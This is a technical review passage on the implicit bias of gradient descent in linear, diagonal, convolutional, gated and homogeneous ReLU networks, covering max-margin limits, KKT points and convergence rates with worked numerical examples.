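Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, proved that a fully connected linear network of any depth with a single output converges to the same separator as a plain linear classifier. They assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, replaced these assumptions with conditions on the data and the starting weights.

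Their proof follows the individual layers. Let g be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to β, which is the direction in which a plain linear classifier would move. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

dW_k/dt = (W_L ⋯ W_{k+1})ᵀ gᵀ (W_{k−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

Multiplying this on the right by W_kᵀ gives the same matrix as multiplying the formula for layer k+1 on the left by W_{k+1}ᵀ. It follows that

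W_{k+1}ᵀ W_{k+1} − W_k W_kᵀ

never changes during training. Taking the trace shows that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers is constant too, so the layers *balance*: if one grows without bound, they all do.

The same identity pushes each layer toward rank one. W_L is a single row, so W_Lᵀ W_L has rank one. W_{L−1} W_{L−1}ᵀ equals that rank-one matrix plus a constant matrix, which matters less as the weights grow. So W_{L−1}, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix whose output direction is parallel to W_L. The same argument applies to each earlier layer down to W₁. In the limit, each layer's output lies along a single direction, which is the only direction the next layer responds to, so none of a layer's norm goes to signals that a later layer discards.

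For two layers that are already balanced and aligned, the motion of β has a short formula. With r for the unit vector along β,

dβ/dt = ‖β‖ (g + (g·r) r).

Unlike in a plain linear classifier, β moves faster the longer it is, and the part of g along β is doubled. The direction of β still converges to the max-margin direction. Ji and Telgarsky show that if the part of β perpendicular to ŵ exceeds a fixed size, the gradient stops adding to the perpendicular part of W₁. Since W₁ keeps growing, its perpendicular part becomes negligible by comparison.

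Their theorem requires a starting point with a non-zero gradient and a loss no higher than that of β = 0, and support vectors that span the same space as the data. Training can fail when the starting loss is too high. For example, suppose a two-layer network has output u = w₂·w₁ on a single input x = 1 with label +1. If w₂ starts at exactly −w₁, both vectors shrink towards zero together and the loss never falls below its value at β = 0.

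The result for gradient descent with finite steps is less practical. Ji and Telgarsky require steps that shrink as the weights grow, and for four layers with norms of about 9, their formula for the logistic loss gives a step size of 0.000000025. They do not prove a rate of convergence.

They also looked for alignment in AlexNet, a convolutional network with ReLUs, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of its three dense layers, they divided the largest singular value by the Frobenius norm, which gives 1 for a rank-one matrix. The ratios ended far above their smallest possible values of 0.03, 0.016 and 0.32. A random matrix also exceeds that minimum, by up to a factor of two, so it is fairer to compare the final ratios with those at the start of training. Ji and Telgarsky describe the effect as a reduced form of alignment.

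### The running example with two linear layers

Take x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4) again, both labelled +1, and a linear network with two hidden units. Let W₁ start with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and let W₂ start at (1, 0). The overall predictor is then zero, so the condition on the starting loss holds. Gradient flow on the exponential loss keeps the weights in the form

W₁ with rows (0, b) and (1, 0), W₂ = (c, 0), with c² − b² = 1,

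so β = (0, cb), which is along the max-margin direction (0, 4). After t = 1,000,000 the two-layer network and the plain linear classifier compare as follows:

| | Plain linear classifier | Two linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| β | (0, 46.9) | (0, 66.2) |
| Output on each point | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| Total loss | 0.000016 | 0.00000013 |

Depth has cut the loss by a factor of more than 100 without changing the separator. The two layers both have norm 8.2 because they started with equal norms. The singular values of W₁ are 8.1 and 1. The smaller one remains from initialization and never shrinks, so W₁ approaches rank one only because the larger one keeps growing.

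Symmetry keeps β vertical here. If β starts to one side, it still turns towards the vertical axis, but for the same amount of growth it turns more slowly with two balanced layers than with the plain classifier. Close to the axis, the horizontal part of β shrinks like exp(−4b) for the plain classifier and like √b exp(−2b) for two balanced layers, where b is now the vertical part of β.

Depth does not change the answer because, as Gunasekar and colleagues show, the smallest weights that build a given β from L fully connected layers have a total squared norm of L‖β‖^(2/L). For β = (0, 4) and two layers, this is 8, with a norm of 2 in each layer. The total increases with ‖β‖, so the smallest weights that reach output 1 on every point also give the shortest β. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches this global optimum over all the weights if it classifies every point correctly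 at some time.

These results are for networks with a single output. With several outputs, β is a matrix, and Gunasekar and colleagues expect depth to matter. Earlier results on matrix problems imply that training two layers maximises a margin measured with the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. Training a single layer maximises a margin measured with the square root of the sum of squared entries. The section on image classifiers discusses deep linear networks with several outputs as models of neural collapse.

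### Structured weights change the separator

When the weight matrices are restricted, the weights with the smallest norm need not give the β with the smallest Euclidean norm. In a *diagonal* network, every matrix except the last is diagonal, so β_i is the product of the weights along a separate chain for input coordinate i. With two layers, the smallest sum of squares for a pair of numbers with product β_i is 2|β_i|. The smallest squared norm of all the weights that produce β is therefore 2 Σ|β_i|, so minimizing the norm of the weights selects the β with the smallest sum of absolute values. Such a β tends to be *sparse*, with many coordinates equal to zero.

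A convolutional layer slides a filter along the input. In the networks that Gunasekar and colleagues studied, the filter is as long as the input and wraps around at the end. The discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a vector as a sum of waves, turns these layers into diagonal ones. Training a two-layer convolutional network therefore favours a β with few non-zero Fourier coefficients.

The two-point example cannot distinguish these networks, because (0, 4) is the best separator under all three measures. A single training point at (2, 1) with label +1 can:

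| Two-layer linear network | What it minimises | Limiting direction for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Euclidean length of β | (2, 1) |
| Diagonal | sum of absolute entries of β | (1, 0) |
| Convolutional | sum of absolute Fourier coefficients of β | (1, 1) |

The convolutional network's solution is a constant vector, so it is dense but has only one non-zero Fourier coefficient. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) plots the same effect during training, with fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks starting from the same β and following different paths.

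Sparse limits can take even longer to appear than max-margin ones. Suppose both layers of the diagonal network start at (1, 1) and train by gradient flow on the point (2, 1). Then β₂ equals √β₁ throughout, so β₂/β₁ shrinks only like 1/√(log t). At t = 1,000,000, β is about (7.6, 2.8), and its direction is still 20 degrees from the limit. With starting weights of 0.1, it is within about 2 degrees by then. The starting scale of a diagonal network therefore strongly affects any realistic run, although it does not affect the limit.

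With three or more layers, the initial weights can affect the limit itself. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces β with L diagonal layers is L Σ|β_i|^(2/L), which is not convex for L above 2. If three diagonal layers all start at (p, q), with p and q positive, and are trained on the same point (2, 1), the limit is (1, 0) when q is less than 2p and (0, 1) when q is greater. The network can therefore converge to (0, 1) even though that direction needs larger weights to reach output 1. For deep convolutional networks, Gunasekar and colleagues accordingly prove only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions.

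Even a two-layer network can converge to a suboptimal direction. Vardi and colleagues give the example of a diagonal network trained on the point (1, 2) with both layers initialized at (1, 0). The weights on the second coordinate are zero and receive zero gradient, so training converges to the direction (1, 0), although the best direction is (0, 1). Vardi and colleagues also show that a two-layer linear network without shared weights does reach the global optimum if no hidden unit vanishes in the limit. In a diagonal network, every sparse limit violates this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cases where it would be most useful.

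For linear networks of any depth, including those with sparse or shared weights, Vardi and colleagues also prove the weaker property that each layer of the limit is optimal given the others. Any improvement therefore has to change at least two layers at once.

Real convolutional networks have short filters, many channels and non-linear activations. Gunasekar and colleagues expect these networks to have some related preference for sparse frequencies, but they don't prove it.

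### Gated linear networks

A *gated linear network* is non-linear in its input, but its gates don't depend on the trained weights. Each hidden unit has several weight vectors and a fixed rule that selects one of them for each input, for example by which side of a random hyperplane the input lies on. The choice is the unit's *context*, and the list of choices across all units is the input's global context γ. For inputs that share a global context γ, the network is linear with predictor β_γ.

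Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, worked out where gradient descent takes such a network when all its layers train. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes an exponential-tailed loss that goes to zero and weights that converge in direction, and it excludes a few pathological cases. The limiting direction is then proportional to a KKT point of

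minimise ‖w‖² subject to yₙ f(xₙ; w, γₙ) ≥ 1 for every n,

where w lists every weight in every layer and f is the network's output.

This problem looks like the SVM of Corollary 8, but f is no longer linear in w, so a KKT point may not be an optimum. The problem also doesn't split into a separate SVM for each context, because each weight is used in many contexts.

The sharing ties the predictors together. Take two hidden units with two contexts each and a single trained output weight per unit. The predictor for contexts i and j is

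β_ij = ζ₁ᵢ + ζ₂ⱼ,

where ζ is a unit's output weight times the weight vector for its context. Then β₁₁ − β₁₂ = β₂₁ − β₂₂, so three of the four predictors determine the last one. In general, H hidden units with C contexts each allow only (C−1)H + 1 free choices. A network with 50 units and two contexts has up to 2⁵⁰ predictors, of which it can set 51 freely.

The sharing also changes the norm that training keeps small. As in a diagonal network, the sum of squared weights needed to build a unit's ζ is smallest when its size is split equally between the two layers. That minimum is 2‖ζ_h‖, where ζ_h lists the unit's vectors for all its contexts. Training therefore favours a small sum of the norms ‖ζ_h‖, not of their squares. Statisticians call this penalty the *group lasso*, and it tends to set whole units to zero, keeping only those that improve the margin.

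### Frozen ReLU gates with both layers trained

A ReLU unit with a frozen gate is a gated unit with two contexts, one of which has its weight vector fixed at zero. Lippl and colleagues call a network of these units a frozen-gate ReLU network. For two layers, its limit minimises Σ‖ζ_h‖, subject to the units that are on for each point giving that point an output of at least 1.

The running example shows how training every layer differs from training the hidden layer alone. Suppose the network has three units with frozen gates. Unit A is on for both points, B only for x₁, and C only for x₂.

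| Trained weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer only, output weights fixed at 1 | (0, 0.42) | (0.84, 0.21) | (−0.84, 0.21) |
| Both layers (products ζ) | (0, 0) | (0.94, 0.24) | (−0.94, 0.24) |

Training only the hidden layer minimises a sum of squares, which spreads the work over all three units. Training both layers drops A.

Lippl and colleagues state that the limit is a global optimum of this problem, which is convex in the ζ_h. Their proof has a gap for units that vanish in the limit. Optimality also requires that switching such a unit on would not help, and they don't prove this. For example, if B and C start with all their weights at zero, they never move, and A ends up alone at (0, 4), with a total norm of 4 instead of 1.94. Vardi and colleagues avoid the same obstacle by assuming that no unit vanishes. The gap probably matters little for random starts, because a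 unit that could improve the margin then grows faster than the others.

### Comparing the limit with trained networks

Because the two-layer problem is convex, a standard solver can find the infinite-time solution without running gradient descent. Lippl and colleagues applied such a solver to MNIST, with digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. They trained on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 images and tested on 12,000 others. The gated networks had 10 to 100 hidden units with two or four contexts each, defined by random hyperplanes. They repeated each setting with three random seeds.

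One experiment compared a network trained by gradient descent with two SVMs, both with the same tied predictors. The SVM that minimises the group-lasso norm was slightly more accurate than the trained network. The SVM that minimises the ordinary Euclidean norm of the predictors did much worse, especially with few hidden units, and its errors correlated only weakly with the trained network's. So the tied architecture alone does not explain the trained network's accuracy, because the norm also matters.

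Accuracy is a loose test of the theorem, though, and the individual predictions agreed less well. Even the group-lasso SVM disagreed with the trained network on more than 10% of the test images. Two classifiers with independent errors and an error rate of 10% each would disagree on 18%, so this is closer than chance but far from convergence. Lippl and colleagues suggest that training was too short, or that gradient descent reached a different KKT point. Short training seems more likely because the problem is convex. They trained for 3,200 steps, for a total gradient flow time of only 80, while the diagonal example above was still 20 degrees from its limit at a time of 1,000,000.

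They then trained ordinary ReLU networks with 10 to 100 hidden units on the same task and asked how well three different SVMs reproduced them:

| SVM | What it takes from the trained network | Match with the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random frozen gates | nothing | correlated accuracy, many different predictions |
| Learned frozen gates | the gates at the end of training | higher accuracy, closer predictions |
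| Hidden-layer activations | the gates and the first-layer weights | the closest, and more accurate than the network itself |

The SVM on hidden-layer activations is the last-layer case from earlier in this report. Its good match is less surprising than it looks because it keeps the trained first layer and fits only one weight per hidden unit, whereas the SVM with learned gates refits all the weights. The gap between the SVM with learned gates and the trained network grew with network width. The gates are clearly part of what the network learned, but on this task they don't determine the rest of the learned weights.

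### Where a network stores what it learned

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, had already tested how much the gates matter in deeper networks, using two copies of the same architecture. The first copy processes the image and passes only its gates to the second, which uses them in place of its own ReLUs. The researchers trained the second copy's weights from a new random initialization.

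Their best-known result is for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With frozen random gates, the retrained weights reached a test accuracy of 67.09%. With gates copied from a trained network they reached 79.68%, close to the ordinary network's 80.32%. Gates copied after only 10 epochs gave 72%, and accuracy rose steadily with later copies, reaching 79.43% after 60 epochs.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that the gates store "almost all" of the information that a ReLU network learns. Their other experiments support a weaker claim. The last column below gives the share of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network that the learned gates closed:

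| Network and optimiser | Random gates | Learned gates | Ordinary ReLU | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| Convolutional with global pooling, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
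| Convolutional with global pooling, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

The share ranges from half to nearly all. Each figure is the best test accuracy in a run, averaged over five runs, which slightly inflates every column.

The phrase "stored in the gates" could also be misleading. The second network's weights were trained on the full labelled training set, so the gates did not supply the answers by themselves. Computing the gates for a new image also requires all of the first network's trained weights. The experiment does show that the second network performs nearly as well when it uses only the on/off states of the first network's activations and not their sizes.

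The comparison with infinitely wide networks originally motivated Lakshminarayanan and Singh. The gates of such a network stay fixed during training, and it behaves like a *kernel method*, a linear model with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In 2019, Arora and colleagues reported 77.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for such a kernel. This lies between the results for random and learned gates, and Lakshminarayanan and Singh took it as evidence that ordinary networks outperform the kernel because they learn their gates. The comparison is not exact because the kernel belongs to a different network, which scored 83.30% when trained at finite width, as they note in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality* (2021).

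They also worked out the kernel for a wide fully connected network with frozen gates. Up to a constant, the similarity of two inputs is

(x·x′) × the product over all hidden layers of the share of units that are on for both inputs.

Small changes in the gates therefore compound with depth. If two images of the same class share 40% of the units in each of four layers, instead of the 25% expected from random gates, their similarity rises by a factor of 1.6⁴, or about 6.6.

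In their 2021 paper, Lakshminarayanan and Singh took the separation further by replacing the second network's image input with a constant 1, so that it received information about the image only through the gates. They also shuffled the order in which the layers of gates entered it. Neither change hurt accuracy significantly in a network that scores about 80% on CIFAR-10. They then removed the ReLUs from the network that computes the gates, so that each gate depended on the sign of a linear function of the image. The resulting *deep linearly gated network* still reached at least 83.5% of the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-110, two much larger networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It is noticeably less accurate but far easier to analyse.

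Fiat and colleagues took the opposing view in 2019, arguing that ReLU networks work mainly because of their trained weights and that the gates matter little. In their experiments with one hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary ReLU network was only marginally better than one with random gates. The MNIST rows above are consistent with this, since random gates already reach about 96%. The two positions differ mostly in the task difficulty and network depth they consider.

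### Later work on gates

More recent papers examine the gates that networks learn. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) studies the deep linearly gated network, in which a path through the layers is active only for inputs on the positive side of one hyperplane per layer. Gradient descent moves these hyperplanes so that they enclose regions where the target function is smooth. The paper's hypothesis is that the same mechanism operates in ReLU networks.

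*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) converts a ReLU network into a gated linear network that imitates it. Such a gated network always exists. To find the gates, the procedure trains the ReLU network several times, records the hidden activations at various stages and clusters the units by the inputs that activate them. On the paper's main task, four clusters recovered exactly the gating pattern used in the theoretical analysis.

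*The Sign Code* (2026) makes the broadest claims so far, arguing that the signs of the hidden units' inputs contain sufficient information, that their effect dominates that of the magnitudes when one intervenes on a network, and that their geometry is linked to generalisation. It extends these claims to smooth activation functions that preserve the sign. The max-margin results don't extend to these functions, because a smooth activation is still nonlinear when the sign of its input is fixed. Transformers have a similar problem even with ReLUs, because attention lies outside the piecewise-linear analysis, as Pérez-Corral and colleagues point out.

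## Training every layer of a ReLU network

The linear theorem applies to separating a fixed set of points. The points are not fixed when every layer of a ReLU network trains, because the effective inputs change with the weights and the gates can switch.

One can still write down a margin problem for the whole network. List all the weights in one vector θ and

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yₙuₙ(θ) ≥ 1 for every n,

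where uₙ(θ) is the output on point n. Unlike the SVM, this problem is not convex. The argument with two swapped units, which showed this for a single hidden layer, now works even without ReLUs, because the output contains products of trained weights. Weights can therefore satisfy the first-order conditions without being the best ones, and for ReLU networks in general the first-order conditions are all that anyone has proved.

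### Homogeneous networks

Multiplying every weight of an L-layer ReLU network without bias terms by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L, so the network is *homogeneous* of degree L. Bias terms in the first layer preserve this property because they scale like the weights in that layer. A bias b in the second hidden layer breaks it, because in v σ(w₂ σ(w₁x) + b), scaling every parameter by c multiplies w₂ σ(w₁x) by c² but b only by c.

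The direction of θ alone decides the predictions of a homogeneous network, so the natural quantity to follow is the *normalised margin*, the smallest yₙuₙ(θ) divided by ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed where it goes under gradient flow. Their theorem starts at a moment when the total loss is already small, below 1 for the exponential loss or below log 2 for the logistic loss. At that point every training example is on the correct side, since one wrong example would cost more than the whole allowance. From then on:

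- the loss goes to zero and ‖θ‖ to infinity;
- a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases;
- every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ is, after rescaling, a KKT point of the margin problem above.

In 2020 Ji and Telgarsky proved that θ/‖θ‖ has only one limit point, so the weights converge in direction. Their proof covers networks built from standard components, including ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling.

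The theorem assumes that training reaches the small loss, which the running example has shown is impossible from some starts. It does not require the gates to settle. If a unit's input on some point is exactly zero in the limit, the KKT conditions allow any average of the gradients with the unit on and off. The three-point model of Nguyen and colleagues, whose gates switch forever, needs this freedom.

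For gradient descent with finite steps, Lyu and Li assume that the network's output is twice differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU but allows its higher powers, such as max(0, z)³. So for ordinary ReLU networks, their theorem covers only gradient flow.

### Why the margin grows

The proof is short enough to follow in full for the exponential loss. Write qₙ = yₙuₙ, ρ = ‖θ‖, ω = θ/ρ for the direction, and ℒ for the total loss, the sum of the exp(−qₙ). The smoothed margin is

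γ̃ = log(1/ℒ) / ρ^L.

The smallest qₙ gives the largest term in the sum, so with N points γ̃ differs from the true normalised margin by at most (log N)/ρ^L, which goes to zero as ρ grows.

Homogeneity supplies one identity. Differentiating qₙ(cθ) = c^L qₙ(θ) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives θ·∇qₙ = L qₙ. Gradient flow moves θ along Σₙ exp(−qₙ)∇qₙ, so

½ d(ρ²)/dt = L Σₙ exp(−qₙ) qₙ ≥ L ℒ log(1/ℒ).

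The inequality holds because no single term exp(−qₙ) exceeds ℒ, so every qₙ is at least log(1/ℒ).

Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖dθ/dt‖². This splits into a part from growing longer, (dρ/dt)², and a part from turning, ρ²‖dω/dt‖². Putting the pieces together gives

d(log γ̃)/dt ≥ L ‖dω/dt‖² / (d(log ρ)/dt) ≥ 0.

Growth along the current direction lowers the loss at least enough to keep γ̃ from falling, and any turning raises γ̃ further.

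If we measure time by log ρ instead of t, the inequality bounds the integral of the squared turning speed, because γ̃ cannot exceed the largest possible margin. Since log ρ goes to infinity, there must be moments when θ hardly turns. At such a moment the update is almost parallel to θ, so θ is almost a non-negative combination of the gradients ∇qₙ, with nearly all the weight on the points with the smallest outputs. In the limit, these properties become the KKT conditions.

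The direction ω may not converge even if its squared speed has a finite integral. For example, if ω moves at speed 1/s at time s = log ρ, the integral of the squared speed is finite but the distance travelled is infinite. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky showed that for real architectures the path of ω has finite length, so ω converges.

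Lyu and Li also restate the limit θ̂ as the solution of an SVM whose inputs are the gradients ∇uₙ(θ̂). These are the effective inputs of Corollary 8, taken for all layers at once. But they depend on θ̂, so we can write down this SVM only once we know θ̂.

### How slowly the limit arrives

Lyu and Li's rates generalise those for linear models. In a network with L layers, the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and the norm grows like (log t)^(1/L). At t = 1,000,000, (log t)^(1/L) is 13.8 for one layer, 3.7 for two and 1.3 for ten. A weight that has stopped changing shrinks relative to the norm only as fast as the norm grows, so a deep network's weights can be very far from their limiting direction even when the loss is tiny.

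Experiments are consistent with this. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01. The normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but it had reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss went below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers to represent.

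The slow rate is provable in at least one non-linear network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, used two ReLU units with biases and fixed output weights, and two training points on a line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1. The best decision threshold is 0, halfway between them. Once each unit has switched off for the other unit's point, the threshold sits at

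x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, and the denominator grows like log t, so the threshold approaches 0 at the rate 1/log t for almost all starting weights. If the constant and the step size are both 1, the threshold is still about 0.07 from 0 at t = 1,000,000.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster because they can contain this small one. They also warn that accelerated methods, which take longer steps as the loss falls, could overshoot and switch ReLU units off permanently. Lyu and Li's accelerated runs on MNIST don't seem to have had this problem.

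### KKT points that are not optima

Return to x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and train both layers of

u = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x).

In Theorem 3.2 of Vardi and colleagues, the first unit starts active on both points, with v₁ > 0, and the second starts inactive on both. As before, the second unit never moves, and the first fits both points by itself. The theorem for homogeneous networks applies once the loss is small enough. The rescaled limit is w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0) and v₂ = 0, with a squared norm of 8.

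Giving each point its own unit takes less than half of that:

| | One unit for both points | One unit per point |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and v₁ | (0, 2) and 2 | (0.96, 0.24) and 0.98 |
| w₂ and v₂ | (0, 0) and 0 | (−0.96, 0.24) and 0.98 |
| Squared norm | 8 | 3.9 |
| Normalised margin | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Distance from x₁ to the nearest input with output 0 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Total loss at t = 1,000,000 | 0.00000013 | 0.00000006 |

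The last row assumes that gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from small weights that already point along the directions in the column. The two losses differ by a factor of about two, so the loss curve would give little reason to suspect that the first network is four times easier to fool.

The solution in the first column isn't even a local optimum. For small ε > 0, tilting w₁ to (ε/2, 2 − 2ε) and switching the second unit on with w₂ = (−√(2ε), 0) and v₂ = √(2ε) keeps both outputs at exactly 1. This reduces the squared norm from 8 to 8 − 4ε + 17ε²/4, which is about 7.96 at ε = 0.01. Gradient flow misses this improvement because the second unit's weights stay where they started, a nonzero distance from the region where the unit would switch on. That distance shrinks to zero only relative to the growing norm of the weights.

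Vardi and colleagues say only that such a start has constant probability under standard initialisation. For these two points, the chance of getting the required gates was about 1.2% when only the hidden layer was trained. The active unit's output weight must now also start positive, which halves the chance to about 0.6%.

This trap is much rarer in wider networks. Suppose a unit is on only for x₁ and has a positive output weight. When its two layers are balanced and it points along x₁, its weights grow at a relative rate of 1.03 times the slope of the loss on x₁. If both points have the same loss, the vertical unit's weights grow at a relative rate of only 0.5 times that slope, so the first unit eventually overtakes it, however small it was at first. With ten random units, 99.6% of initialisations contain at least one unit that is on for only one of the two points and has a positive output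 weight.

The gap is again unbounded. For points (1, c) and (−1, c), the one-unit solution has squared norm 2/c and the two-unit solution 4/√(1 + c²). At c = 1/100 these are 200 and about 4. As c shrinks, the cone of directions for which a unit is on for both points also narrows, so in this family the bad start becomes less likely as the gap grows. At c = 1/100 its probability is about one in 100,000. Vardi and colleagues note that small perturbations of the inputs don't remove the problem.

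Training can also get stuck when no unit is idle. Vardi and colleagues place four points at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1, and start with four units, each pointing at a different point. Training keeps them there, with a squared norm of 8. Turning all four units by the same small angle lets each one contribute to the output on a second point. At 45 degrees, every point gets half its output from each of two units, and the squared norm can fall to 5.7. Training gets stuck because each unit's input is exactly zero on the two neighbouring points, so the unit is on the edge of switching on for both.

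For two-layer networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues prove that the limit is a local optimum if no unit has an input of exactly zero on any training point. It may still be far from the global optimum. For example, if we add a third point (0, −1), also labelled +1, to the running example and start one unit pointing straight up and the other straight down, the limit has squared norm 10, and no unit has an input of zero on any training point. The network with w₁ along x₁ and w₂ along (−5/4, −1) has a squared norm of only 5.1. With shared weights, as in a convolutional layer, or with a third layer, the limit may not even be a local optimum.

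### One layer at a time

A weaker property is that each layer of the limit is optimal when the other layers are held fixed. Deep linear networks have this property, as the previous section reported, but ReLU networks do not always have it. In the example with four points, rotating the hidden units reduces the norm without changing the output weights, so the hidden layer is not even locally optimal given the output layer.

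Vardi and colleagues prove a local version for any depth. Suppose that in the limit no unit in layer l or above has an input of exactly zero on a training point. A small enough change to W_l then doesn't change any gates, so the outputs are linear in W_l, as in Corollary 8. Among weights that keep those gates, the margin problem for layer l is convex, so its KKT point is optimal. Other gate patterns may allow a W_l with a smaller norm, so this guarantees only a local optimum.

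### What survives for the last layer

The last layer has no gates above it, and the argument becomes much stronger. Let hₙ be the features that the limiting network θ̂ gives to training point n, and v̂ its last layer. The output is v·hₙ, so its gradient with respect to v is simply hₙ. The part of the KKT conditions that concerns the last layer reads

v̂ = Σₙ λₙyₙhₙ, with λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 whenever yₙv̂·hₙ > 1,

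together with yₙv̂·hₙ ≥ 1 for every n. These are the KKT conditions of the SVM on the features hₙ. That problem is convex, so v̂ solves it. The last layer of a homogeneous ReLU network therefore converges in direction to the max-margin separator of the network's own limiting features, even when θ̂ as a whole is a poor KKT point. Units with inputs of exactly zero cause no difficulty, because the features change continuously when a unit switches.

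In the running example, the limit w₁ = (0, 2) gives both points the features (1/2, 0). The SVM constraint for both is then v₁/2 ≥ 1, so the SVM solution is (2, 0), the same last layer that training produced. The better network has features (1.02, 0) and (0, 1.02), and its last layer (0.98, 0.98) is the max-margin separator for them. The trained network falls short only because its hidden layer gives the two points identical features, as the vertical layer did when only the last layer was trained.

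This also fits the earlier estimate for drifting features, in which the last layer could still converge to its separator if the features grew together more slowly than log t. In a homogeneous network with L layers of weights, every layer ends up with the same share of the squared norm. The last layer therefore grows like (log t)^(1/L) and the features like (log t)^((L−1)/L), which is slower than log t at any depth.

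Retraining only the last layer of a fully converged network, on the same training points and without a penalty, would therefore give the same separator. A different result has to come from different data or from real training stopping long before the limit. With several classes, the argument gives the K-class SVM instead. It does not determine what the limiting features look like, which is the subject of neural collapse.

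### Data for which the limit is the global optimum

In some settings, such as deep linear networks or orthogonally separable data, one can rule out the poor KKT points or show that training avoids them. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* that every KKT direction has the largest possible margin on the orthogonally separable data that Phuong and Lampert studied. The next section covers the separate theory of very wide two-layer networks.

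Lyu and colleagues' own result is for two-layer leaky ReLU networks with both layers trained. Their data are linearly separable and symmetric, so that whenever x is in the training set with label y, −x is there with label −y. On such data the best network is a linear classifier. To see why, replace a unit with weights w and output weight a by two smaller units, one with weights proportional to (w, a) and the other to (−w, −a). On symmetric data this does not reduce the normalised margin, and the pair computes a multiple of

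σ(w·x) − σ(−w·x) = (1 + s) w·x,

where σ is here the leaky ReLU and s its slope for negative inputs. The result is linear in x, and the best linear direction is the max-margin separator.

Adding the mirror images (−1, −1/4) and (1, −1/4) with label −1 changes the best solution in the running example. A unit that points along x₁ now responds almost as strongly to (1, −1/4), which has the opposite label. Giving each positive point its own unit no longer works, and the vertical direction, which was the poor solution, becomes the best one.

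Poor KKT directions still exist on some symmetric data, but Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small enough weights avoids them at any width. In their proof, the units line up along two opposite directions early in training, while the outputs are close to zero, and stay aligned to the end. The result is fragile, because adding three suitable points to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier whose margin is not the largest.

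Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, train only the first layer of a leaky ReLU network on nearly orthogonal data, without assuming symmetry or small starting weights. In this setting the margin problem has exactly one KKT point, which is the global optimum, and gradient flow from any start reaches a loss small enough to guarantee that it converges in direction to that point. In the limit, every training point is a support vector, all units with positive output weights are identical, and all units with negative output weights are identical. The decision boundary is linear. It need not be the max-margin boundary, but with equal numbers of positive and negative units and a leaky slope of 0.1, its margin is at least 55% of the maximum.

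This result requires a severe condition on the data. If all the inputs have the same length and the leaky slope is 0.1, their squared length must be at least 3,000 times the number of points times the largest inner product between two of them. Frei and colleagues checked how much of the result carries over to CIFAR-10, which does not satisfy the condition. They measured the *stable rank* of the first layer, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of these squares, and equals 1 for a rank-one matrix. With 512 units and TensorFlow's default initialisation, the stable rank never fell below 74. With smaller starting weights, it dropped quickly to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. The starting scale therefore matters a great deal in a real run, even where it has no effect on the limit.

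### Networks that are not homogeneous

Most modern networks are not homogeneous, because they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or smooth activation functions. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise in a convolutional network with bias terms too, but could not prove that it must rise.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, give a proof for networks that become homogeneous as their weights grow. The network's deviation from homogeneity of degree M must grow more slowly than ‖θ‖^M. For instance, v·(x + σ(Wx)) has a term of degree 1 and a term of degree 2, and the second dominates when the weights are large. The proof also requires a smaller starting loss than Lyu and Li's does. The larger the deviation at the current norm, the lower the loss must be before the theorem applies. The conclusions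 are the same as before, with a nearly increasing margin, convergence in direction, and a limit that satisfies the KKT conditions.

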